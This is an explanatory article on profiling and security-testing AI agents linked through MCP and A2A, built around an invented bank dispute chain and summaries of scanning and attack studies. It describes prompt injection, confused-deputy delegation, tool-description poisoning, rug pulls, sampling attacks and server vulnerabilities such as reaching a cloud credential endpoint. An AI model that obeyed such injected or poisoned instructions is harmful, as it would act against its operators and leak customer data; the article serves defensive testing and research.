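# Profiling and security testing of AI agents connected through MCP and A2A

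## Connected agents and what it means to profile them

An AI agent is a language model placed in a program that lets it call tools or other agents to carry out a task. Many of these connections use one of two open standards. An agent's host program uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to find and use tools and data on a server, and an agent uses the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) to find another agent and give it a task. A security tester needs to know what a connected agent can do and what systems are behind it. Other organisations may own some of those systems, which makes testing technically harder and means the tester may need their permission.

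### Agents and tool calls

A language model by itself only produces text. To make an agent, a developer writes a program around the model and supplies descriptions of some tools. Each description gives the tool's name, a short explanation of its purpose, and the arguments it takes. If the model's output contains a request for a tool, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues. One round of this is a tool call. A support agent might make several tool calls before it replies to a customer, such as one to look up an account and another to fetch recent card payments.

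The program holds the passwords and access keys, so a request from the model runs with the program's permissions. Those permissions are the agent's authority. The model receives everything as text: the developer's instructions, the customer's question, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls. Training makes models better at separating instructions from data but does not guarantee that they will, and many attacks on agents exploit this weakness.

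### How MCP connects an agent to tools

Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presents MCP as a way to avoid building a custom connection for every new data source, as developers then had to. With MCP, the operator of a data source writes one server, and any application that supports the protocol can use it.

The protocol has three roles. The host is the application, such as Claude or ChatGPT, that the user works with and that runs the model. The client is the part of the host that handles the connection to one server. The server offers the tools and data, and it may run on the user's own computer or at another company.

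An experimental draft extension for file transfers, described on the Model Context Protocol blog in November 2026, shows how the roles divide the work. A user wants to save a PDF, and a server offers a tool for saving files to a folder. The server's description of the tool marks one argument as a file, so the client fills it in and the model does not have to. Before anything leaves the host, the host gets the user's approval; if no user is present, the agent's policy determines whether the transfer may go ahead. The client then calls the tool with only the file's details, and a large file goes straight to storage without passing through the model. Because approval takes place in the host, a tester who watches only the server may be unable to tell whether a person agreed to the action.

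Tools on MCP servers can do more than fetch documents. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) describes a server for the 3D program Blender and another that lets an agent direct robot dogs and industrial machines. A careless test call to a server like the second could set heavy equipment moving.

### How A2A connects an agent to other agents

In A2A, a client agent asks a remote agent to do something. Rijo (2026) describes the steps of this exchange in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*. The client agent first fetches the remote agent's Agent Card, a structured text file in JSON format that lists the agent's name, address, skills and login requirements. The client agent then logs in using one of the methods on the card and sends a message. The remote agent may answer at once or open a task, which is a unit of work with its own identifier that the client agent can track.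 A task can pause if the remote agent needs more information or further credentials. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and the remote agent returns any output as a document, an image or structured data.

The client agent sees only what the remote agent returns, not its reasoning, memory or tools. Rijo calls this property opacity. It is deliberate, and companies have good reason to want it. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) lists as an advantage that agents from different platforms can divide up work without sharing internal memory. Opacity also makes testing harder, because a remote agent can have powerful tools that no message to the client agent mentions.

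A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes MCP as the vertical layer, which connects an agent to its tools and databases, and A2A as the horizontal layer, which connects peer agents. In practice, the two differ in how much the caller specifies. An MCP call names one tool and supplies its arguments, while an A2A message can state a goal in ordinary language and leave the remote agent to work out the steps, which may include calling other agents.

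The distinction between the two has become less sharp, however. According to Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias*, in November 2026 Anthropic extended Claude's support for MCP servers that run long jobs in the background and for servers that pause a call to ask the user for confirmation. Both functions resemble those of an A2A task. An operator can also put a whole agent behind an MCP tool, so a tester who knows that something is a tool knows how to call it but very little about what will happen afterwards.

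### Dates and adoption

Anthropic released MCP as open source on November 25, 2024, and Google announced A2A on April 9, 2025. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) presents A2A as a way for business agents to collaborate on jobs such as ordering laptops or planning supply chains.

Google and Anthropic both soon moved their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Google donated A2A on June 23, 2025, according to its article *A year of open collaboration* (2026). The founding group also included Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation*, 2025). On December 9, 2025, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) announced its formation under the Linux Foundation, with MCP as one of its first projects, and Anthropic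 promised that the protocol's governance would not change.

A2A reached version 1.0, its first stable specification, in March 2026 and added signed Agent Cards, which let a client agent check cryptographically who issued a card. In August 2026, A2A joined MCP in the new Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) also reports that IBM had merged a competing protocol into A2A a year earlier.

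Both specifications are still changing. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes the fifth release of MCP, named for its date. This release made the core of the protocol stateless, so each request now carries the details a server needs to process it. The maintainers plan the next release for March 30, 2027. Rijo lists A2A 1.0.1 as the stable version in November 2026 and 1.1 as a release candidate. Testers therefore need to record the date and protocol version with their findings.

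It is harder to measure how widely people use the two protocols. Soria Parra and Delimarsky, lead maintainers of MCP, report more than 700 million downloads of its development kits in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, against just over 90 million in November 2025. Automated build systems can download the same package repeatedly, so the figure is a poor guide to the number of agents in service, and Diario TI notes that it has not been independently verified. Tool calls are better evidence of use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January, although this ratio does not show how many calls they made.

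The usual figure for A2A is its number of supporters, which rose from about 50 organisations at launch to more than 150 in April 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation still gave "over 150" in August. Supporting a standard takes less effort than running it, and Rijo counts only 5 of 22 AI firms as users, though that result depends heavily on which 22 were chosen. Huawei does use A2A between Celia, the assistant built into its operating system, and agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to such assistants so that users can start messages or calls through them. It seems that MCP is much more widely used and that A2A carries some live traffic between companies.

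Some products use both MCP and A2A. Gilbane's *Adobe integrates agentic CX Enterprise Coworker into AI platforms* (2026) describes one, an Adobe marketing agent that people can use from within ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft Copilot. Adobe also supplies ready-made MCP connections from the agent to Amazon Ads, Snowflake and others. A marketer could type a request into one company's assistant, and a second company's agent could process it and affect an advertising account at a third.

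### The bank example

An invented case with the same structure makes the testing problems easier to follow. A bank runs a public support assistant, agent A, which customers reach through a chat window. Agent A has a mail tool on an MCP server. When a customer disputes a card payment, agent A uses A2A to pass the dispute to a payment processor's agent B. Agent B has a case database on its own MCP server and passes fraud checks to agent C at a third firm.

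A hop is one transfer of a request from an agent to a tool or to another agent. A dispute that reaches C has made two hops between agents, plus any tool calls along the way. Delegation means handing a task from one agent to another, often along with some authority. The customer sees only the answer in the chat window.

### What profiling is

Profiling an agent means compiling a structured record, called a profile, of what the agent can do, what it is connected to and how the tester knows each of these things. It is easy to neglect recording how the tester knows them, and a profile without that information can mislead badly.

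A profile entry such as "agent A can send mail" may rest on different kinds of evidence. The tester may have read it in the tool list that the MCP server returns on request, which is called enumeration, or asked A in ordinary language what it can do, which is called interrogation. The tester may also have received a test message from A. The tool list comes from the software that runs the tools, but it can include tools that A has no permission to use. A's own answer comes from a language model, which may leave tools out or make them up. The test message proves that A could send mail to that address at that time, but not that it could write to anyone else.

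Agents further along the chain are harder to profile. A tester who cannot contact B directly may try relayed probing, which means sending B questions through A. An entry about C obtained this way relies on A's report of what B reported, and the profile should record that.

Three other activities overlap with profiling. *Fingerprinting* identifies the product or model in use, such as the language model inside agent A. Two banks could give the same model entirely different tools, so a correct fingerprint can leave a profile almost empty. *Vulnerability scanning* compares software versions and settings with a list of known flaws. A scan might find that the mail server runs an outdated library, but it would miss A's ability to forward a dispute to another company, because the bank built A to do that. *Attack testing* tries to make the system do something it should not, such as reveal another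 customer's case. A profile gives the attack tester a list of things worth trying, but does not show that any of them would work.

The separation is less clear in practice. Asking A about its tools may be harmless, but confirming that the mail tool works requires sending an email.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the model treats as an instruction, even though the text's author had no right to give one. For example, a stranger sends the bank a letter about a card dispute that includes an order to approve the refund. Agent A's model reads the letter as part of its work and approves the refund as if the bank had told it to.

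The condition that the writer has no right to give instructions matters because plenty of legitimate outside text contains instructions. MCP servers, for example, can now supply Claude with "skills", directions for using a service well. Diario TI points out that this gives a server's supplier some influence over how Claude uses it, and that Anthropic's announcement does not explain how anyone reviews the directions. Whether a sentence is an injection depends on who wrote it and what the operator allowed that person to decide, and a model cannot reliably determine either from the words alone.

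A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. For example, a customer who is allowed to see only her own dispute asks agent A for the details of someone else's. A passes the request to agent B, which returns the details because it has permission to read every case in the database.

The idea is decades older than language models. The customer in this example asked an ordinary question, without any trick, and no program along the way checked the request against her own permissions. The two problems can also combine. An injected sentence in a letter can trigger an action that only the agent's authority makes possible, so the stranger who wrote it in effect uses the bank's permissions.

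### Three questions about the chain

An outside tester using the chat window sees only A's replies. The bank can also read A's logs, the mail server's tool list and the messages that A exchanges with B. But the bank knows B only through what B returns, and it may not know that C exists. The payment processor knows about C and the case database, but it does not see the customer's original words unless A forwards them. Quite possibly nobody sees the whole chain.

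Some failures appear only when agents are connected. Suppose the bank tests A with the letter about the refund, this time using a version of A that cannot approve anything. A only forwards the text to B, so the bank marks the test as passed. The payment processor tests B and finds that it ignores instructions from strangers and carries out those from the bank's agent, which has logged in properly, so B passes too. Once the two are connected, the stranger's sentence reaches B inside a message from the bank's agent, and B may act on it. Authority can also grow wrongly as it passes between agents. It should follow the rule of attenuation, which allows authority to shrink but never grow at each hop, and a test of one agent alone cannot show whether the chain follows that rule.

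A security test's scope is the set of systems and actions that the test has permission to touch. The bank can put its own agent, A, in scope, but owning A does not entitle it to authorize tests of the processor's agent, B, or the fraud firm's agent, C. Yet a tester who types an invented dispute into the bank's chat window may cause B to open a case and C to run a fraud check. The result of that check may be the tester's first sign that C exists.

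## What an MCP server discloses

An MCP server has to describe its tools to the clients it accepts, because a language model cannot call a tool without knowing its name and arguments. A tester can send the same requests as an ordinary client and read the same answers. In the bank example, the tester connects directly to the mail server with credentials from the bank, without involving agent A's model. But the answers are only claims by whoever wrote the server, and they leave out much of what a tester wants to know.

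### Opening a connection

Under earlier versions of MCP, a connection began with a handshake. The client sent an `initialize` message with its protocol version and capabilities, and the server replied with its own. A remote server could then give the client a session ID to repeat in later requests. The July 28, 2026 version removed both the handshake and the session, as Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records. Every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities.

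A tester can start instead with `server/discover`, a request that every server must now support. The reply, defined in Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026), lists the protocol versions the server supports and the kinds of things it offers, such as tools or stored data. It should also give the name and version of the server software, and may include instructions for a language model on using the server well. Ordinary clients can skip this request and call a tool straight away, so its absence from a server's logs means little.

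The software name and version may match a known flaw, but the server reports them itself and the protocol does not verify them. The instructions are often worth reading closely. If the bank's mail server instructed the model to use the disputes mailbox for card payments and the general mailbox for everything else, the tester would learn that there is a second mailbox.

Testers will encounter both versions of the protocol for some time. The client in Model Context Protocol's official TypeScript library still performs the 2025 handshake by default, according to the library's guide *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*. A tester who tries only the new request could wrongly conclude that an older server is down.

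### Reading the tool list

The client next sends `tools/list`, and a server that offers tools must answer. An invented entry for the bank's mail server could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_customer_mail",
  "title": "Send mail to a customer",
  "description": "Sends a message from the disputes mailbox and files a copy in the case archive. Use this after opening a dispute.",
  "inputSchema": {
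    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": { "type": "string", "description": "Recipient address" },
      "body": { "type": "string" },
      "case_id": { "type": "string", "description": "Dispute number, such as D-20418" }
    },
    "required": ["to", "body"]
  },
  "annotations": { "destructiveHint": false }
}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines these fields. A call must use the tool's `name`. Names should be unique within a server, but two servers may use the same one, so a profile should record the server along with the tool. The `title` is for display to people. The model reads the `description` when it decides whether to call the tool. In this entry, the description also reveals a case archive that does not appear in any of the arguments.

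The `inputSchema` lists the tool's arguments. Here, `to` accepts any text, so nothing in the entry limits mail to the bank's own customers. The server may still check the address when a call arrives, so this needs testing before it is reported as a finding. The `case_id` argument is optional, so the tool can apparently send mail unrelated to any dispute. Some tools also have an `outputSchema`, which describes the structure of their results and can show a tester what kinds of records the server holds.

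The `annotations` are hints about a tool's behaviour, and this one marks the tool as non-destructive. A client must treat annotations as untrusted unless it trusts the server they come from. A tester should do the same, since a supplier could label a harmful tool harmless, by mistake or on purpose.

A server sends a long tool list in pages, so a tester who reads only the first page will miss tools. The reply also includes how long a client may keep the list before fetching it again. If that period is a day, agent A may still be using yesterday's list when the tester fetches a new one.

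A server may also list only the tools that the caller's credentials permit, so a tester with an administrator's login may see tools that agent A never sees. The bank's tester therefore needs to repeat the request with A's credentials and keep both lists. The 2026 version forbids a server to vary the list between connections or because of earlier requests on the same connection. If the server complies, two testers with the same permissions should get the same list from requests made at the same time.

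Servers can also offer resources and prompts, each with its own listing request. A resource is a piece of data with an address, such as a file or a database record, and the address can reveal folder or table names. The resource list may be incomplete, because a tool can return links to resources that are not on it. A prompt is a ready-made text with blanks to fill in, such as a letter rejecting a dispute.

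Error messages can supply some of the missing information. A call to a tool that does not exist produces a protocol error, while a call to a real tool with a bad argument should produce an explanation that helps the model correct the call. From that explanation, a tester might learn that the recipient must be an existing customer, a rule missing from the entry above. But sending a deliberately faulty call goes beyond reading, and a server with weak checks may execute it.

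A tester who works with the bank can also use the logs from its network gateway. According to the announcement of the 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, requests over HTTP now carry the method and the tool name in their headers, so the gateway can log which tools agent A calls without decoding the rest of each message.

### Requests from the server

A server sometimes needs input from the client side before it can finish a call. In elicitation, it asks the user for information or confirmation. In sampling, it asks the host's language model to generate a response. Older versions of MCP let the server send these requests to the client over an open connection. In the 2026 version, the server returns a result marked `input_required` that contains its requests. The client collects the answers and resends the original call with the answers attached.

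These questions can reveal rules that the tool list does not mention. If the mail server asks for approval only when a message has more than 50 recipients, the tester learns that the tool can send bulk mail and when it needs approval. In the Model Context Protocol announcement, a manager at Supabase, a database company, describes plans to use such questions to confirm the cost of a new project and a query that would delete data.

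Elicitation can use a form that the client displays or a web page that the user opens in a browser. In *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions*, Barbettini and Dawson proposed the web page for passwords, payments and logins to other companies' services, so that this sensitive information never passes through the client. A tester who records the client's traffic would see the page's address, which may identify a company behind the server, but not what the user did on the page.

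Sampling matters for security because the server writes text that the host's model then reads. The 2026 version deprecates it, so new software should not adopt it, but it will keep working for at least twelve months. A server may use sampling or elicitation only if the client has declared support for it. If a call needs a capability that the client has not declared, Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires the server to return an error that lists what is missing. A tester can use this rule to find out whether a tool depends on the user or the model, but only by calling the tool.

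### Login and authorization

The first MCP specification, in November 2024, did not require remote servers to check who was calling, because its designers mainly had local tools in mind. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the later changes to the specification. In March 2025 it adopted OAuth 2.1, a framework in which a separate login service gives a client a token with limited permissions, called scopes. The June 2025 version required each server to check that a token was meant for it and introduced a standard document where clients can look up which login service a server uses.

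The client also needs an identity. Under dynamic registration, a client can register itself with a login service that has no record of it. In the November 2025 version, the preferred method was instead for the client to publish a description of itself at a web address. The July 2026 version deprecated dynamic registration and forbade clients to reuse one login service's credentials with another.

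Login is optional in MCP, so an operator can put a server on the internet without it and still follow the protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets rules for operators who choose to require login on a remote server, while a local server takes its credentials from the computer it runs on.

A server can disclose information even when it refuses a request. If the request has no token, the server can point to a public document that names its login service, and it should state which scopes (permissions) the caller needs. If the token has too few scopes, the server should list the ones needed for that action. A tester could learn from this that sending mail requires a separate permission from reading it. The public document may list scopes too, but the list may be incomplete because the server can require others.

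### What the listing leaves out

The mail tool's entry doesn't show what happens after a call. The server might use the bank's own mail system or pass each message to an outside delivery company. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers with OAuth and found that 81 connected to another service on the user's behalf. Such a server is itself a client of another organisation, but its tool list has no field for disclosing this.

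The list also omits the server's own permissions. The mail server reaches the case archive with a credential that agent A never sees. If that credential can read every customer's case, a tool that appears to fetch one message may be able to fetch any customer's messages. Finding out requires checking the archive's access settings or testing whether the tool can read a case it should not.

The tool list also has no field showing whether an agent is behind a tool. A tester can look for signs, such as an argument that accepts a request in ordinary language or a call that takes minutes, but a slow search engine would look much the same. The 2026 version of MCP moved long-running jobs, called tasks, into an optional extension and removed the request that listed them, so a tester cannot get a list of the jobs a server is running.

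A tool list also covers only one server. A profile should name the other servers the host uses, because tools that are safe alone can be dangerous in combination.

### Descriptions that work as instructions

A tool's description normally contains some instructions for the model. In the invented example, the bank's supplier uses the mail tool's description to tell the model to use the tool after opening a dispute, which is legitimate advice. Tool poisoning is the placing of instructions in a tool's description, or in another field the model reads, to make the agent act against its user's or operator's wishes.

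The supplier of the mail server could add an instruction to a tool's description to send a copy of every message to an outside address. Agent A may obey, since the instruction looks like any other guidance about the tool. The host usually gives the model the descriptions of all its tools at once, so a poisoned description can affect how the model uses other tools, even if the tool it describes never runs.

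Automatic checks can catch the crude cases. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes a scanner, Corvus, that searches descriptions for 47 known patterns of injected instructions. Corvus scores a match on wording alone below 40 out of 100, too low to appear in its report. That caution makes sense because legitimate descriptions are also full of commands. An instruction to copy messages to an archive could be theft or a record-keeping rule, and to find out which, a tester would have to ask the bank who owns the archive.

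A server can change its descriptions at any time, so a review done before installation can become outdated. Researchers call a harmful change after approval a rug pull. A server that has promised to announce changes should notify subscribed clients, but the notice shows only that the list has changed, not what is different, and a dishonest server can choose not to send it.

Corvus tests for this by fetching the tool list twice, the second time after 30 seconds or after calling a tool. It reports a problem if a tool's name or argument schema has changed without notice. As Padilla describes it, the comparison does not include the main description, so a server that rewrote only that text could pass. A server could also pass by waiting a week before making any changes.

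A more reliable method is to save the complete list, along with the server's instructions and prompts, at the time of review and compare them with a fresh copy before each test. The host can do the same and ask for approval again after any change. Neither check would detect a change to the tool's code if its description stayed the same. For example, the supplier could leave the mail tool's entry unchanged and start copying messages on the server.

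### Whether MCP makes attacks easier

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) argues that the design of MCP worsens the prompt injection risk that already existed when applications gave tools to language models. Servers declare their own capabilities without having to prove anything, and through sampling a server can present its text to the model as if the user had written it. The paper also objects that the specification sets no boundary between servers that share a host, so the output of one can influence how the model uses another.

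Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios on five MCP servers to measure the effect. They adapted 710 of the scenarios from two existing collections, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and wrote 137 for features specific to MCP. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. For comparison, they connected equivalent tools to the models directly, without MCP, and used the same attack texts.

Attacks succeeded 26.4% of the time without MCP and 52.8% with it. With MCP, the success rate rose from 31.2% to 47.8% for instructions inside a resource and from 28.4% to 52.1% for manipulated tool responses. It rose most, from 19.7% to 61.3%, when one server tried to affect the use of another. The abstract gives the increase as 23–41%, but the increases in these results range from 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points.

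It is unclear why the protocol would have such a large effect. If the tools, attacks and prompts really were the same, the model read much the same text in both conditions. The way the test software presented tool results may explain part of the difference, in which case another host could give quite different figures. The three models also date from 2024, so the success rates are a poor guide to current agents.

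Sampling attacks succeeded in 67.2% of cases, with no figure for comparison because direct tool connections have no equivalent. The paper lists sampling among the capabilities that a server declares, although in the specification the client declares it. The results are also out of date, because the paper analyses a specification from 2024. Today a server can request sampling only while answering a call, and only from a client that supports it. This gives attackers fewer opportunities, but a malicious server can still make a harmful request when such a client calls it.

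The 2026 version does less to answer the objection about shared hosts, since none of its changes separates one server's output from another's once both reach the model. Maloyan and Namiot also measured how such separation would affect attacks and ordinary tasks. When the host asked the user before information passed between servers, attack success across servers fell from 61.3% to 31.7%, and the agent's completion rate for ordinary tasks fell from 94.2% to 87.4%. Blocking all such transfers reduced attack success to 8.7% but also reduced task completion to 61.8%. A bank whose agent must look up a case and then write to the customer could hardly block all transfers.

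### Scanning the internet for MCP servers

Researchers can use the same listing requests to survey servers they do not own, although this raises questions of consent. Finding the servers is difficult because an agent has no standard way to discover which web domains run an MCP server, as Serra notes in an Internet-Draft, a proposal for a technical standard. Researchers have to assemble candidates from other sources and then check them.

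Padilla ran a program called Petrel four times between July 15 and 24, 2026. Petrel collected addresses from eleven sources, including code repositories, directories of MCP servers, public records of web certificates and search engines for internet-connected devices. It then sent each address the older MCP handshake and counted a server as confirmed if the reply was valid. The four runs confirmed 640 distinct servers.

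Corvus then tested 414 of them. The other 226 refused the test messages, gave replies that Corvus could not use or had gone offline. Corvus has 34 test modules. Thirteen examine what a server declares about itself, and 21 interact with the running server. Padilla did not run the modules that try to overload a server.

The study reports that 380 of the 414 tested servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. Padilla sometimes calls these servers unauthenticated, but many used a fixed token or an access key instead. In the third run, anyone could call the tools of 106 out of 464 servers (about 23%) without credentials. The selection of servers probably raised the 91.8% figure, because Petrel set aside servers that answered with a login error, as servers with properly working OAuth are likely to do.

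#### What Padilla confirmed and what Padilla inferred

Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities to the servers' maintainers after checking each by hand. Nineteen of them are public, and the other 49 were still under a 90-day embargo when the paper appeared. The evidence for the public cases varies in strength:

- In one server, Padilla put text into a template that the server used to instruct a language model, and the text then appeared word for word in the model's answers. This is a direct observation.
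- In a document search server, a manipulated query produced a much larger response than a normal one. Padilla inferred that the database had run the manipulated query, and did not read the contents. The maintainer released a patch, which supports the inference.
- A third server had a tool that fetched any web address. Padilla pointed it at the internal address where Amazon's cloud hands out credentials, and the reply took 11.9 seconds, against 0.3 seconds for the comparison request. Padilla concluded that the server could reach that address and that the credentials were accessible.

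The last conclusion goes further than the evidence. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, and the maintainer later restricted the tool to approved addresses. But a cloud credential service normally replies within milliseconds, so a wait of nearly twelve seconds fits a failed connection at least as well as a successful one. Padilla retrieved no credentials, for good ethical reasons, and so could not confirm whether the connection succeeded.

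Padilla identified 687 tools that offered to run system commands without a login, based on their names, descriptions and arguments, and sent nothing beyond harmless test commands. Some of these tools may run commands in a sealed environment where they can do little damage, so the figure is not a count of computers that an attacker could take over.

The paper's totals for each type of flaw also need careful reading. For example, it lists 47 servers with signs of tool poisoning and 38 with signs of command injection. These counts come from automatic modules whose error rates Padilla has not yet measured, and one person did all the manual checking.

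#### Why the counts differ

Padilla's count of 640 servers is low compared with other published figures. On May 1, 2026, Padilla searched Censys, a company that scans the internet and sells access to the data, and got about 21,000 results. Zhou and colleagues confirmed 7,973 servers in a study from the same month.

| Source | How it found servers | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys search, May 2026 | Search of one company's scan data | Search results | About 21,000 |
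| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | Two scan search engines, then a handshake | Internet address and port | 7,973 confirmed from 28,715 candidates |
| Padilla, July 2026 | Eleven sources, then a handshake | Web address | 640 confirmed over four runs, with up to 4,110 candidates per run |

Most of the difference comes from how the candidates were collected, before any testing. Zhou and colleagues searched scan data for traces of MCP traffic and began with seven times as many candidates as Padilla's largest run. Padilla relied more on directories and software packages, and a package's home page is often just a website, not an MCP server. The Censys figure counts search results, and Padilla did not send a handshake to each one.

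The counts also use different units. One service can run at several internet addresses, and Zhou and colleagues counted each address and port separately. When they examined 1,118 servers that supported dynamic registration, they set 387 aside as redundant. If the rest of their data is similar, the number of distinct services is well below 7,973. They found one false positive in a random sample of 100.

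The two studies' login figures also differ. Zhou and colleagues found that 40.55% of servers required no login, 29% used a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth. About 70% therefore lacked OAuth, compared with 91.8% in Padilla's study, but the share of completely open servers was higher than in Padilla's third run. Different populations and different definitions of an open server probably explain much of this. Quoting either study's percentage as the rate for MCP servers in general would be unwise.

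Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. However, one was a company's customer database meant for internal use, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

Servers that required a login were not safe either. Zhou and colleagues tested the login process of 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Of these servers, 96.6% had flaws in dynamic registration itself. The researchers could test only servers that supported dynamic registration and let an outsider complete the login. This excluded servers with stricter corporate access controls, so the result may be too pessimistic for a bank.

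#### Servers that disappear

Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on July 21, 193 (41.6%) no longer answered as MCP servers on July 24. Padilla attributes the losses mainly to short-lived installations, such as previews of unfinished software and programs on developers' laptops. Only 9 of the 41 servers with the most severe ratings (22%) disappeared.

However, some of the change may come from the scanner. Between the second and third runs, the number of confirmed servers rose from 140 to 464, while the number of candidates grew by only 13%. It seems unlikely that so many new servers appeared in three days, so Petrel may have missed hundreds in the second run and some in the last one too. Servers may also have blocked it after earlier visits. A tester should expect addresses to go out of date quickly but should not rely on the exact rate.

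These surveys cover only servers reachable from the internet, so they miss local servers and those inside company networks, where the bank's mail server would probably be. Future surveys will need to try `server/discover` as well as `initialize`. Petrel and the program that Zhou and colleagues used both recognise a server by its reply to `initialize`, so they would miss one that supports only the 2026 version, which has no such handshake.

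## What an A2A agent discloses

A tester can read an A2A agent's Agent Card before sending the agent any task. But the card does not have to list the agent's tools or the other agents it uses, and A2A has no check that the card is accurate. In the bank example, the payment processor could write a complete and accurate card for agent B without mentioning agent C.

### The Agent Card field by field

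The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines 14 top-level fields for a version 1.0 card, eight of them required. A short invented card for agent B could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Dispute Agent",
  "description": "Handles disputed card payments for partner banks.",
  "version": "2.3.0",
  "provider": {
    "organization": "Example Payments",
    "url": "https://payments.example"
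  },
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "https://agents.payments.example/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0",
    "tenant": "disputes-eu"
  }],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true, "extendedAgentCard": true },
  "securitySchemes": {
    "partnerLogin": { "oauth2SecurityScheme": { "flows": {
      "clientCredentials": {
        "tokenUrl": "https://login.payments.example/token",
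        "scopes": {
          "disputes.write": "Open and update disputes",
          "refunds.approve": "Approve refunds"
        }
      }
    }}}
  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain", "application/pdf"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "card-dispute",
    "name": "Card dispute review",
    "description": "Opens a case, checks the payment for fraud and returns a decision.",
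    "tags": ["disputes", "fraud"]
  }],
  "signatures": [{ "protected": "...", "signature": "..." }]
}
```

| Field | What the tester learns about B | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| `name`, `description`, `version` | Its stated purpose, and a release number to compare with later tests | The language model inside it |
| `provider` | The company that answers for it | Whether another company built or hosts it |
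| `supportedInterfaces` | Where to send requests, and in which protocol version | How many other agents share the address |
| `capabilities` | It can stream progress updates and has a longer card for callers who log in | What the longer card adds |
| `securitySchemes` | Its login service and the permissions that service can grant | Which of these permissions agent A holds |
| `defaultInputModes`, `defaultOutputModes` | It accepts PDF files, so a stranger's letter could reach it whole | How it processes the files |
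| `skills` | It opens cases and checks payments for fraud | Which tools and companies do the work |
| `signatures` | Somebody signed the card | Whether the signature is valid, and whose it is |

The login entry in this card includes a permission to approve refunds, which no skill mentions. The specification describes skills as things an agent is likely to do well, so the list does not limit what B can do. A tester should record refund approval as a possible capability and look for other evidence of it.

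Operators use the `tenant` value to route requests when several agents share one address, so the processor may run other agents there. An agent can also list several addresses for different message formats or protocol versions. Different formats must offer the same operations and accept the same logins, which a tester can check. Requests should state their A2A version, because an agent must treat a request without one as version 0.3.

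B's card leaves out the optional `securityRequirements` field, which would list the login and permissions a caller needs. A skill can also have its own security requirements. The specification's sample card calls the field `security`, so a tester's software should look for both names.

#### The extended card

Because `extendedAgentCard` is true, a caller who logs in can request a second card. It may list more skills, and agent B may return different versions to different callers. The bank's tester should fetch it with agent A's credentials and keep both cards.

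A tester may be able to read an agent's extended card without having permission to give the agent a task. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, the reference for A2A agents on one of Google's services, lists an extra permission for sending a message that is not required for fetching the extended card.

#### How signing works

To sign a card, the issuer converts everything except the `signatures` field to a standard form, so that spacing and field order make no difference, and computes a signature with a private key. The signature's header names the key and may give a web address for the matching public key. A client converts the card it received in the same way and checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if someone has changed B's address since the card was signed.

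Signing is optional. The specification recommends that clients verify at least one signature before they trust a card, but does not require it.

### How a client finds the card

An operator can publish the card on its own web domain at a fixed path, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. A tester who knows the processor's domain can request that file directly. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the path ended in `agent.json` until version 0.3 in July 2025, so both are worth trying.

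A client can also search a registry, which is a catalogue of agents. A2A has no standard interface for registries, so a tester has to learn how each one works and get access to it. A2A Project's *agent discovery* noted this gap in 2025, and Ghumare still listed it in September 2026. Google Cloud's *Call an agent using its registry A2A endpoint* describes a registry that requires a viewer's role to search and a separate permission to call an agent. Calls go through a Google proxy, so the address in the registry may not show where the agent runs.

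In the third method, direct configuration, the operator puts the card or its address into the client's settings. The bank and the processor have a contract, so they would probably connect A to B this way. An outsider could search the web and every public registry without finding the connection, but the bank can find it in A's settings.

Under a newer proposal, specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, a company would publish one file on its domain that lists both its MCP servers and its A2A agents. A tester could then find every listed server and agent with one request.

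### Why B's card can omit C

Opacity is a guiding principle of the A2A specification, meaning that an agent does not have to disclose its tools or reasoning. The agent card therefore has no field for tools, subcontractors or the agent's own permissions. Storyteq, a marketing software company, warns developers in its documentation not to expect tools, permissions or model selection in its agents' cards.

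An MCP tool list is more specific than an A2A agent card because it names each operation and its arguments. B's card lists one skill and no arguments, and B decides which of its tools to use. Ghumare points out that skills have no formal meaning in A2A, only names, tags and examples, so a developer needs either a language model or hand-written rules to match a task to an agent.

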